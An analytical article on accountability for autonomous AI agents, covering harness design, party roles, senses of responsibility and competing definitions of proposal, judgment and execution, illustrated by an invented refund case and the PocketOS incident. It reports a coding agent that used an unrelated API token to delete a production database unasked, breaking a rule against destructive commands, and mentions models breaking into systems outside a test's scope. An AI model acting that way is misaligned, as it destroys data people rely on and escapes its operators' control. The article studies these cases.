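# Accountability for the actions of autonomous AI agents, and the terms used to analyse their incidents

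## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which carries out a task over several steps without a person choosing each one. Businesses use agents to write and run software, answer customers, manage advertising campaigns and pay refunds. Sometimes an agent does harm, for example by deleting records that someone needed or sending money to someone who was not owed it. Several parties may then have to answer for the harm: the company that trained the model, possibly another company that built the product around it, the business that used the product, the staff who chose its settings, and the person who typed the request. The study of accountability for AI agents is concerned with which of them owes an explanation, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor. It draws on moral philosophy, law and the methods engineers use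 to investigate accidents.

Many earlier AI systems only gave advice. A program scored a loan application or flagged a shadow on an X-ray, and a loan officer or doctor then decided what to do and acted. An agent takes over some or all of what that person did. The software that makes this possible is fairly simple.

### How a model comes to act

Most agents contain a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move money on its own. Programmers get round this by giving the model a list of tools. Each tool is a described operation, such as "look up an order", with blanks for the model to fill in. Engineers call the model's filled-in request a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, includes issuing a refund for a lost order as an example of a tool.

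A tool call is still only text. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it in describing how that company's Claude models operate. Other software does the running, in a loop:

1. The software sends the model the task and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, with the name of a tool and the details filled in.
3. The software carries out the operation, or blocks it.
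4. The software sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before.
5. The model returns another tool call, and the loop repeats, or it returns a final answer and the loop ends.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the layer between the model and its environment and divides it into eight components. Two of these limit what an agent can do. The permission model sorts actions into those that go ahead automatically, those that need someone's approval and those that the harness forbids. The sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent inside a working sandbox can still delete a file it had no permission to delete.

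The choice of harness affects what the same model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the test had only 50 tasks, so the difference is between about one success and six. They also cite a preliminary OpenAI result on a more worrying behaviour, its models' tendency to break into computer systems outside the scope of a test. The measured tendency could fall more than a hundredfold from a research set-up to a released product's harness and instructions. OpenAI measured this itself, on one evaluation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cases. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute an agent's conduct to the model alone when another company may have written the harness.

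Whose computer performs the action depends on the tool. According to Anthropic, the customer's own application runs the code for most tools, but Anthropic's servers run it for a few, such as web search.

### One refund, two ways

In an invented case, an online marketplace sells lamps on behalf of small independent sellers. A customer writes 45 days after delivery to say she no longer wants an £80 lamp. The seller accepts returns for 30 days, but the marketplace's policy file still shows a 60-day window from the holiday season.

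In the first version, the marketplace's AI assistant only advises. A clerk pastes in the customer's message, and the assistant answers that the return is within the window and recommends refunding £80. To issue the refund, the clerk has to open the payment system and click. The clerk may remember that the holiday window has closed and stop, or may approve the refund without checking, as people sometimes do. Either way, someone with authority to pay has seen this particular refund before any money moves.

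In the second version, the customer types her request into a chat window, and an agent handles it. The model returns a tool call to fetch the order, then one to fetch the policy, then one to refund £80. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, and only the refund call changes anything outside the agent. The harness checks that call against a permission rule that lets refunds under £100 go ahead automatically and holds larger ones for a supervisor. It then instructs the payment system to refund the customer, and the marketplace deducts the £80 from the seller's balance, without anyone at the marketplace reading the exchange.

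The clerk no longer clicks to approve the refund. That click combined the judgment that this refund could go ahead with the payment itself. The harness now makes the payment, but it is harder to say what became of the judgment. The nearest thing to it is the £100 rule, which a member of staff wrote weeks earlier for all small refunds. That person was deciding about a whole class of cases without knowing about this lamp or this seller, so they could not have noticed what was odd about this refund.

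Businesses can replace the clerk with a person who sees only high-risk decisions. OpenAI advises that agents pass such decisions, including large refunds, to a human, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Businesses can also replace the clerk with a second model. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, an agent for programmers, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic has made this the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions.

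A business can also check the agent's work afterwards. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, uses a refund agent like this one as an example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It tells businesses to have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges, and to correct the agent's instructions quickly when a problem appears. It also asks for a "human in the loop", but in the refund example that person reviews a run of exchanges and does not approve each payment. Such a reviewer might well find the outdated policy file, but only after the £80 has been paid.

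The same model in the same product can either advise or act, depending on a setting. Anthropic describes a "plan mode" in Claude Code in which the agent researches and proposes changes but does not edit source files until the user approves.

### The parties to the refund

The developer is whoever builds the model or the agent product. Here there may be two, a company that trained the model and a software firm that built a refund agent on top of it. The marketplace is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own activity. Its support-systems team is the operator, because it wrote the £100 rule, loaded the policy file and can switch the agent off. The customer is the user, because she gave the agent its task. The seller is an affected third party, someone who is affected by the action but did not ask for it.

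When the system only advised, its user was the clerk, a trained employee. Letting the system act removed a step, and it also meant that the user was now a member of the public who stood to gain £80.

One party can hold several roles. If the marketplace had bought access to a model and written its own harness, it would be a developer as well as the deployer. Gertler and colleagues note that some popular harnesses come from the makers of the models and others from companies that sell code editors, so a model and its harness may come from the same firm or from different ones. A freelance programmer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop is deployer, operator and user. Official vocabularies often use broader categories. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the NTIA, a US government agency, uses "AI actor" for everyone with an active part in a system's life cycle, and within that group separates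 those who make a model available from those who deploy it for a specific use. Statutes divide the roles differently again.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the seller asks who is responsible for her missing £80. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) shows that all three parts of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" can vary. The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. The paper marks the decisions, actions and omissions of machines with an asterisk to distinguish them from those of people. "Is responsible for" has four senses, which the paper adapts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

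Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A is causally responsible for O if A was a cause of it, even if A was not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether A was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for O. For the lost £80, such a set might contain the customer's request, the outdated file, the model's tool call, the £100 rule and the payment code. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not have produced the payment. Every element therefore counts as a cause, so the test helps to list candidates but not to rank them.

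Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Somebody on the support-systems team, for example, had the job of keeping the policy file current. According to Porter and colleagues, a fair assignment should be clear, suit its context, be achievable in practice and not conflict with the person's other duties. Telling one employee to "monitor the agent" when it pays thousands of refunds a day would fail at least the requirement to be achievable.

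Moral responsibility requires more than causing an occurrence and having a role that covers it. In their scheme, an occurrence is morally attributable to A if A was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It is then fair to ask A for reasons. Blame also requires that A fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect. The employee who forgot to replace the file in January may well meet all of these conditions. It is less obvious that anyone at the company that trained the model does, since a model that follows the policy it is given is doing what its buyers want. Some philosophers think that there are harms for which nobody meets the conditions, and they call this a "responsibility gap".

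Someone who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay compensation, and the conditions for liability depend on the branch of law. For negligence, Porter and colleagues list a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty was meant to prevent. Under contract law, only the parties to a contract generally owe each other anything under it. The seller presumably has a contract with the marketplace but probably has none with the company that trained the model.

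The senses of responsibility depend on one another, which is one reason people confuse them. On this account, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but not sufficient for either. The law has exceptions; for example, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself. The confusion has practical effects. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advised patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, and they seem right, since investigators who cannot discuss causes will have trouble preventing the next incident.

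An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, liability or moral responsibility. The legal part of this claim is a matter of fact, since no legal system treats AI systems as persons. They openly assume the moral part, on the grounds that AI systems do not act voluntarily because they cannot choose not to act as they do. This reason will not satisfy everyone, since some philosophers would say the same of human beings. Still, the dominant view is that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, and other writers reach it by arguing that these systems lack consciousness or understanding.

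### Accountability as a relation

Someone can be responsible in all four senses without ever having to explain anything to anyone. Accountability requires an explanation, at least in the narrow sense that the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave the word in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, where he thought the word had become a label for anything admirable. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

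Each part of the definition excludes some cases. If the marketplace publishes monthly figures on its agent's refunds, that is transparency, which Bovens regards as useful for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular body has to scrutinise the figures. If the seller complains and gets an automatic apology, that isn't accountability either, because nobody is obliged to answer her. A court is a forum in the full sense. So is the CMA when an agent's mistakes instead deny shoppers refunds they are owed, because it can take action against the business, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he avoids the word "sanction" to leave room for bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish but can get things put right.

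Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply Bovens's account to AI in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that the forum, which calls for the explanation, need not be the party that delegated the task. For example, the support-systems team takes its instructions from the marketplace's managers, but a judge may ask about the £100 rule. They also observe that a party can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability, where the law requires no fault.

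Many writers use "accountability" more loosely than Bovens does. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of the term. The advantage of Bovens's version is that one can check whether it holds in a given case, here by establishing whether there is a forum that can put questions to the marketplace.

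Cranefield and Oren propose a research programme in which software agents would take part in accountability relationships, both giving accounts and demanding them. They suggest that an agent built to avoid sanctions would put more effort into the goals it has to account for. An agent can already explain a refund, and the explanation may be accurate and might be useful to a forum. But it is hard to think of a consequence for the agent that would help the seller. The agent has no money to repay the £80, and if the marketplace switches it off, the marketplace bears the loss.

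When the marketplace tells her "the AI did it", it may well be telling the truth, because the model's tool call was a cause of the payment. But that doesn't settle whose job it was to replace the policy file, whether anyone could have foreseen the error and should have prevented it, or who must repay her. Porter and colleagues write that inquiries into liability and moral responsibility "cannot stop at the AI system itself". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, warned that talk of transferring moral responsibility to a machine can help people avoid their own. The CMA similarly treats businesses that deal with consumers as responsible for an agent's actions, as they would be for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent.

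## What should "proposal", "judgment" and "execution" mean?

When an agent takes the clerk's place, permission for the lamp refund and the payment itself are separate events, and an investigator needs a separate word for each. Several authors have suggested terms, mostly in 2026. They broadly agree that a proposal is an action that has not happened yet and that execution is the action taking place. They disagree about "judgment", so two people could accept every fact about the refund and still give the seller opposite answers when she asks whether anyone judged it.

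### An older model with four stages

Psychologists and engineers divided automated work into steps long before language models existed. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) lists four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The refund agent automates all four. It fetches the order and the policy, works out that the return is in time, chooses a refund over a refusal, and starts the payment.

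Parasuraman and his co-authors also used a ten-point scale for how much a machine does without a person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. So the model covers permission as a position on the scale, not as one of the four steps.

That suited cockpits and control rooms, where the designer had to decide how much of the job to leave to a trained operator on duty. The refund agent has no operator on duty. The £100 rule permitted the £80 payment, and in other systems permission might come from a second model or another company's server. If we place the agent near the top of the scale, we record that no person stepped in, but not who or what allowed the payment.

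### Permission as a step of its own

*LERA* (Liu, 2026) makes permission a separate step. Linda Liu, an independent researcher, argues that engineers have modelled goals, optimisation, execution and feedback in detail but have given no fixed place to a prior question, "whether execution should occur at all". She calls answering this question "judgment", and distinguishes it from optimisation, which finds a better action, and execution, which carries one out.

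Liu describes most automated systems as "Default-Execute", meaning that an action goes ahead unless someone interrupts it. LERA is instead "Default-Block". Its LERA-J component judges whether execution may proceed and signals the result. Another component, LERA-G, is a gate that keeps every route to execution closed until it receives a valid signal from LERA-J. Liu compares this to a circuit breaker, which carries no current until someone closes it.

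Liu bases the design on two axioms. The first is that execution depends on permission, not on what a system is capable of. The second, which is more useful in an investigation, is that execution must be a consequence of judgment and not merely follow it. Suppose a supervisor emails her approval of a refund, but the payment system never checks for the email. The payment goes out after she approves it, but it would have gone out anyway. The second axiom correctly treats that as a defect, even if the refund was a good one.

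Liu overstates how new this is, though. A harness that holds refunds over £100 for a supervisor already blocks those refunds by default, contrary to her claim that existing approval schemes all leave execution possible by default. Her gate is also an "if–else construct" in software terms, although she denies it, because it opens on a valid signal and otherwise stays shut. It is hard to get round only if there is no other route to the money, which depends on how each business has set up its accounts and passwords. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar boundary for high-risk actions, is more careful on this point. It treats the absence of other routes as a property of each deployment that its specification cannot guarantee.

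Liu also does not settle whether a person must take part in judgment. She writes that the system itself cannot act as judge, but LERA-J may combine algorithms and rules with human judgment. The LERA Institute's *Glossary* has separate entries for "judgment" and "human judgment", which suggests that some judgment is not human. The *Glossary* also describes a "fast path" for reversible, lower-risk actions that rules already cover.

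LERA has little standing so far. The LERA Institute says in its *Standards Initiative* that it has no certification scheme, legal standard or authority to set standards. It offers definitions and educational material, but no specification that an engineer could build from.

### Other meanings of "judgment"

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, discuss a case much like the lamp, in which an agent has valid permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. Ordinary access control can confirm that a refund is under the limit, but not that it needs a manager's approval or that the business has suspended refunds for the season. Their framework, AgentBound, adds a check between permission and execution. The check uses the permission that the owner delegated to the agent, a "constitution" of behavioural rules that the owner signs, and a contract from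 the receiving site that describes what the action does and whether it is reversible.

Software evaluates the proposed action against each of the three sets. Each evaluation produces a "judgment", a data record with a verdict, any limits, any obligations and the version of the rules applied. The software then combines the three records, keeping the strictest verdict and all the limits and obligations. In AgentBound, a person's approval is therefore an obligation that a judgment can impose, not a judgment itself, and it cannot authorise an action that the delegated permission rules out.

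AgentBound would have stopped the lamp refund only if someone had given it the right rule. If the marketplace had copied the outdated 60-day window into the constitution, the software would have let the refund through and issued a signed receipt for it. Two of the three authors work at eBay, but they do not list use in a live business among their contributions, which are a model, mechanisms for delegation and enforcement, and a form of receipt.

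The word "decision" causes similar trouble. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length preprint from October, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and attach a question and a kind of evidence to each:

- **Prediction:** was it accurate and fair? The evidence is the model's documentation and its error rates for different groups.
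- **Recommendation:** what did it rest on? An auditor would look at the agent's reasoning trace and at where its instructions and documents came from.
- **Decision:** did whoever adopted the recommendation exercise "a judgement or a reflex", and could they in fact have overridden it? A decision record should help to answer this.
- **Execution:** did the actor have permission, and can anyone undo the result? Here the evidence is the log of the action and the means of reversing it.

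The paper's checklist treats judgment as a quality that a decision may have or lack. It does not require a person to make the decision, because it counts a model's text as a decision once the agent's planning component adopts it. On that reading, the refund agent had decided before the harness applied the £100 rule, so "decision" covers both choosing the refund and permitting it. The paper also notes that the law sometimes merges the stages. In *SCHUFA*, as the paper reads it, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision itself because the lender relied on it decisively. The paper describes its terms as a working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy.

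A third group of documents concerns records. Yuqiang Wang has submitted several Internet-Drafts on judgment to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit. The meaning of "judgment" has shifted between Wang's drafts. In March 2026, *JEP* (Wang, 2026) defined a judgment as an "atomic declaration" with "accountability effectiveness", made by a person or an AI agent. Another March draft, *HJS* (Wang, 2026), built an accountability layer on top of *JEP*. In that layer, an event marked J is an "initial responsibility claim".

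The September draft, *Judgment Event Protocol (JEP)* (Wang, 2026), defines a J event more broadly, as a signed statement that an actor "expressed or adopted a judgment". The judgment can be an approval, a risk classification or a selection among alternatives, and the actor can be a person, a model, a device or a committee. Wang forbids anyone to treat the event as proof that the judgment was true or authorised, and puts legal liability and moral responsibility outside the protocol. This is sensible, because a signature can show who signed and that nobody has since altered the text, but not whether the signer was authorised to approve a refund, for example. However, a J event was a claim of responsibility in the March HJS draft, and it may now record only that a model rated something as risky.

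These are individual submissions that no IETF group has adopted. The September draft's intended status has also dropped from standard to experimental, and the draft expires in March 2027 unless Wang renews it.

| Scheme | What "judgment" names | Can software judge? | Does a standing permission count? | Does choosing among options count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LERA (Liu) | Whether an action should happen at all | It can contribute; whether a person must take part is unclear | Unclear | No |
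| Four stages (Darapaneni and colleagues) | A quality of a decision, as opposed to reflex | Software can decide; whether it can judge is unclear | No, delegation has its own record | Yes, as part of deciding |
| AgentBound (Kaul and colleagues) | A software verdict with conditions attached | Yes, always | No, it is one input to the verdict | No |
| HJS, March (Wang) | A first claim of responsibility | Apparently, since agents can sign events | Not addressed | Not addressed |
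| JEP, September (Wang) | A signed statement of an approval, choice or classification | Yes | A policy judgment can; delegation is a separate event | Yes |

### Working definitions

An investigator needs terms that pick out particular events and particular people. These seem to do that best:

- A **proposal** is a specific action that someone or something has put forward and that has not yet had any effect.
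- A **judgment** is the determination, by someone or something with authority to make it, whether a proposed action may go ahead.
- **Execution** is the step that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message.

Under these definitions, choosing among options produces a proposal and does not count as a judgment. The agent made a proposal when it picked a refund over a refusal. If that choice counted as a judgment, every tool call would include one, and the answer to "who judged this?" would always be "the agent". In ordinary English, "judgment" does cover such choices, as when people praise a doctor's judgment in choosing a treatment. But a doctor usually has the authority to go ahead with the treatment she chooses, so nobody needs separate words for choosing and approving, whereas an agent that can choose a refund may have no authority to approve one.

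Software can judge if someone with authority has given it that job. The harness did so when it compared £80 with £100 and determined that the refund could go ahead. This wider meaning of "judgment" distinguishes the lamp refund from a refund by an agent with no rules at all, because a business had decided what to allow in the first case and nobody had in the second. It would be defensible to reserve "judgment" for people and call the harness's step a check, since comparing two numbers is arguably not judging and the wider meaning lets the marketplace claim that it judges every refund. But that would put both refunds in the same category. The wider meaning is safe only if the investigator always records who or what judged and who gave it the authority. A judgment can also be careless, and how much a hurried human approval is worth is a separate question from whether it counts as a judgment.

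The £100 rule is a standing permission. It was not a judgment about the lamp, because nobody had proposed refunding the lamp when the rule was written. The judgment came when the harness applied the rule. An investigator therefore has two possible faults to check, since the person who wrote the rule may have set the limit badly or the software may have applied a good limit wrongly. There can also be a standing permission without a judgment. If the marketplace had given its agent the password to the payment system, with nothing in between to check the refund against a limit, the agent might have had authority to pay, but no person or software would have judged the payment.

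A judgment must also be made "with authority". Someone who uses a stolen login to approve a refund can open the gate, but has not made a judgment in this sense. The LERA Institute puts this as "Capability is not authority".

"Judgment" is a better word here than "authorisation", because security engineers already use "authorisation" for what an account may reach or do. Kaul and colleagues found that checking those permissions was insufficient.

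### Cases that strain the definitions

**A person can approve a plan as a whole.** Suppose the marketplace's agent proposes to refund 40 customers whose parcels arrived late, and a supervisor approves. If the plan listed the 40 orders and amounts, she judged 40 proposals at once. If it only described the group, she granted a standing permission, and something still has to check that each refund goes to a customer in that group.

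Now suppose the agent finds 43 late parcels. It is unclear whether "40" was a limit or an estimate. Wu and colleagues address this by having the system store the request in a structured form that fixes some constraints and marks which details later steps may fill in. This works when someone has marked those details, but most plans are ordinary prose, which reasonable people will read differently. The definitions at least make it clear that these people disagree about how much the supervisor's approval covered.

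**An agent that instructs another agent.** The refund agent sends a message asking a warehouse company's agent to cancel a shipment. Sending the message is an execution because it reaches another organisation. For the warehouse agent, the message is only an input. When that agent puts forward a command to cancel the shipment, the command is a new proposal and needs a judgment under the warehouse company's authority.

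The first agent cannot supply that authority just by making a request. The delegation event in the September JEP draft records that someone declared a delegation, but does not prove that they were entitled to. Kaul and colleagues similarly do not let one source of rules widen the limits that another has set.

Many products also split a task among several helper agents inside one harness. If every message between helpers counted as an execution, a short task might contain hundreds. It seems better to draw the boundary around the harness, treat messages inside it as part of the agent's own work, and look for proposals among the tool calls that would have effects outside the harness. This boundary is a convention, and drawing it elsewhere changes the count, so analysts should state where they drew it.

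A read-only step can leak data. Suppose an agent checks a delivery by requesting a page from a courier's website, and includes the customer's name and home address in the URL. The tool is labelled "fetch" and changes no files, but whoever runs the site now has the customer's details. The request should count as an execution because it changes what other people know, which is part of the world outside the agent.

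OpenAI's division between tools that fetch data and tools that take actions would class the request as fetching data, although it is an execution because it discloses information to someone new. A lookup in the marketplace's own order system is different, since nobody new learns anything. Each call therefore has to be classified by its effect, whatever the tool's label. Harnesses often let all "read" tools run automatically, so nobody may notice that a read was an execution until the data has gone.

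**Parameters that change after approval.** If a supervisor approves an £80 refund to the card the customer paid with, and the agent substitutes a different card before the payment goes out, the changed refund is a new proposal that nobody has judged. Wu and colleagues warn that "an approval may cover an earlier object rather than the final one". Circumstances can also change while the parameters stay the same, for example if a clerk refunds the lamp by hand in the meantime.

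Their answer is to delay the judgment until the action is complete in every detail and then tie the permission to exactly that version. The process has several steps:

1. The agent produces a final "candidate" action, with the amount, the recipient and everything else filled in.
2. Software checks the candidate against the policies and the required evidence, and records the result along with the conditions on which it depends.
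3. If the result is positive, the system may issue a grant, which is permission to carry out that one candidate.
4. At the moment of execution the system checks the grant again and uses it up.

The last step also deals with accidental repeats, such as a harness resending a payment after a network fault. In each of 100 trials in the paper's demonstration, a program made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single grant, and exactly one succeeded. The demonstration covers one kind of financial transfer, held in a computer's memory. Staff of a security company co-wrote the paper, which claims only that the specified part of the design runs, not that it is ready for production.

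The scheme is strict, perhaps too strict for small actions. Few supervisors would want to approve a refund again because the agent had corrected a spelling mistake in the covering email. Somebody still has to decide which details belong to the proposal, though for a payment the amount and the recipient clearly do.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live records those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data.

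The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote before anyone had recovered the data. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from live customers. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. This required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a deletion command.

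The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

| Proposal | Who or what judged it | Under what authority | What happened |
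|---|---|---|---|
| Search for and read a token | Crane mentions no check | The agent's access to files | The agent gained a working token; nothing outside it changed |
| Run a command asking Railway to delete one volume | No person; it is unclear whether Cursor's harness checked it | Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion | The harness ran the command, and the request reached Railway |
| Delete the volume (the same request, as Railway received it) | Railway's software, which accepted the token | The token's permissions, which went beyond Crane's purpose in creating it | Railway deleted the volume |
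| No separate proposal to delete the backups | Nobody | Railway's storage design | The backups went with the volume |

Crane writes that the agent "decided" to delete the volume on its own initiative. In the terms above, the agent's choice produced a proposal but was not a judgment, because nobody had given the agent authority to approve deletions.

It is less clear whether Cursor's harness made a judgment. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy a production environment. Crane's account does not establish whether a guardrail examined this command. If one did and passed it, software judged the proposal badly, and the remedy would be a better check. If none did, nothing at Cursor's end judged the proposal, and the remedy would be to add a check.

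Railway's software did make a judgment, but only about whether the holder of this token was allowed to delete this volume. It did not check whether PocketOS wanted to lose its database. Kaul and colleagues describe this gap between having permission and having good reason to act. Crane complains that the command triggered no confirmation step.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the agent produced what he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane treats this as testimony, but a model generated the text afterwards in reply to a question, so it may not describe what actually led to the command. The rule it quotes is also about "destructive/irreversible git commands", and the deletion was a request to Railway, not a command to git, which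 is a tool for managing versions of code. A sensible employee would still have understood the rule's purpose, but a harness that enforced its exact words would have allowed the deletion.

If the agent really did guess, its guess also shows why a proposal has to be the actual call with its parameters. If Cursor had asked a developer to approve deleting a staging volume, the request would have matched the agent's own account of its plan, and a busy developer might well have agreed. Asking for approval would have helped only if the request had shown that the volume also held live data.

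The parties dispute how much authority the token carried. Crane created it to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway gave no warning that it could do more and offered no way to limit tokens to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which reproduces the same deletion command. According to Plushcap's summary of that post, the token covered the whole account, and Railway accepted that it needed to make choosing a token's scope easier. This suggests that narrower tokens were available, though perhaps none as narrow as Crane wanted. Part of the failure lies in how PocketOS set up its access if Crane could have chosen a suitable token, but more of it lies with Railway if he could not, or if Railway's screens hid the choice. In either case, PocketOS never permitted the agent to delete anything,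 and Railway's system accepted the token as authority that PocketOS had not meant to give.

Railway is also hard to place among the usual parties. Anthropic trained the model, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as the developer. PocketOS was the deployer and the operator, and the rental firms and their customers were affected third parties. Railway did not build, deploy or run the agent, but its servers carried out the deletion. An investigation limited to the companies that built, deployed or ran the agent would therefore miss the company that executed the action.

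Railway recovered the data within days, as Crane announced in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. The company also conceded that its API had deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. Deletions through Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already had a grace period. In the Railway help forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone apparently writing for the company explained that the agent's command had used a path without a grace period. Railway has since given that path the same grace period, which is 48 hours according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post.

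The delay splits execution into two steps. An agent can still mark a volume for deletion without asking anyone, but the volume isn't permanently deleted until two days later, and a person can cancel the deletion before then. This is close to level 6 on the scale from 2000, where the machine acts unless someone vetoes it in time. Liu would object that the deletion still executes by default. Even so, the delay would probably have saved PocketOS's records, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes.

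## Can a harmful action leave nobody morally responsible?

Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. The companies behind the agent did not know about the token it found, and Railway's software received a valid token with a valid command. These facts may suggest that the loss was nobody's fault, and philosophers have argued since 2004 over whether that can be true of a harm like this.

### The argument for a gap

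Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that it can. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what led to it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine lack that control over some of its particular acts, because they cannot predict them.
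3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those acts.

Matthias takes the first premise from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and assumes the third. He devotes most of his paper to defending the second.

Matthias writes that the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results while the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer can point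 out that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The error was not a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer may know that, say, 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias replies that this statistic cannot rule out a particular failure.

He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

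Most of today's agents do not fit his description exactly, because the model inside them has usually finished training before anyone puts it to work. They are hard to predict because each step depends on whatever text the model has just received. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists some sources of that text: the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output, and results from tools and other agents. It infers that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an agent. That is true, but we still blame dog owners and lorry drivers, who lack complete control too. To show that nobody is responsible, the argument needs the stronger claim that users, developers and deployers have too little control to be held responsible.

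### Many hands

Responsibility can also seem to disappear when everyone had full control of their own part, because many people contributed to the harm and no single contribution looks large enough to justify blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of "many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. At PocketOS, the stray token, Railway's way of storing backups and Cursor's guardrails all contributed, and each party could say that its own part would have done little damage without the others.

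*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents triggering one another's behaviour, which spreads responsibility across owners, users and designers. It also notes that current systems lack verifiable identity and reliable authentication, so an investigator may be unable to establish whose agent sent a message, let alone who should answer for it.

However, a careless person is no less to blame because others were careless too. Kiener (2025) therefore argues that AI harms tend to produce an "abundance" of responsible people rather than a gap. PocketOS looks like an example to me, because keeping backups inside the thing they back up was a poor choice whatever anybody else did.

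A harmful action with many contributors leaves nobody to blame only if each contribution was reasonable in itself and nobody had, or should have had, the job of checking how the contributions fitted together. This can happen, but is much rarer than a long list of contributors might suggest.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that learning machines are only one of their causes.

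A **culpability gap** occurs when a harm was avoidable but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. AI agents make such gaps more common by taking steps that nobody foresaw. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful.

In a **moral accountability gap**, people can no longer explain to one another why something happened. The paper's example is a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because they are hidden inside an opaque system. Agents probably widen this gap more than the others. The seller could ask the clerk why the clerk refunded the lamp, but when the agent refunds it, nobody at the marketplace has thought about the refund or had a reason for it. The agent will give a reason if asked, but that reason may be no more reliable than the "confession" that Crane obtained.

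A **public accountability gap** arises when citizens cannot get a public body to explain its decisions. The paper attributes it to discretion moving from case officers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public rarely sees. AI agents widen this gap only if a public body uses them, and outsourcing had already caused much of it before agents existed.

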